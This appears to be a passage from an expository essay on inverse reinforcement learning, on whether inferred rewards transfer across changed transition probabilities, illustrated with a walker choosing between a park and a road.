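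In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour want the inferred reward to work under new transition probabilities and constraints in general, not just in one environment known in advance. They prove that this requires recovering the reward up to a constant. For rewards that depend only on the state, the gambles from Amin and Singh's experiments show why. If two such rewards differ by more than scale and a constant, they will rank some pair of gambles differently. A softly optimal expert's choice frequencies would also reveal a difference in scale.

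Skalse and Abate reach their negative conclusion about transfer for rewards that may also depend on the next state. They don't require exact recovery, and they treat the ambiguity as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies in the new environment. But when the transition probabilities change, redistribution can make those optimal policies differ, even if the observer has eliminated shaping.

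For example, we can redistribute the reward for a step in the park by adding 3 if the walker is still there afterwards and subtracting 1 if the walker gets home. At the original probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the average change is zero. If someone then straightens the paths, so that the walker stays in the park with probability only 1/10, the average change becomes 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and the expected reward for a step in the park falls from 0.2 to −0.4.

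| Reward used to plan after the change | Value of the park | Value of the road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4.13 | 3.50 | Park |
| Redistributed reward | 3.48 | 3.50 | Road |

Under the true reward, taking the road loses 0.50. A larger redistribution could make the park look arbitrarily good or bad.

The positive results for two environments avoid this problem through the assumption that the reward for each state and action stays the same when the transitions change. That assumption is reasonable if the walker enjoys each step in the park for itself. If the walker cares about where the step leads, the expected reward changes with the paths, and an observer who treats it as fixed when combining the two environments can infer the wrong reward.
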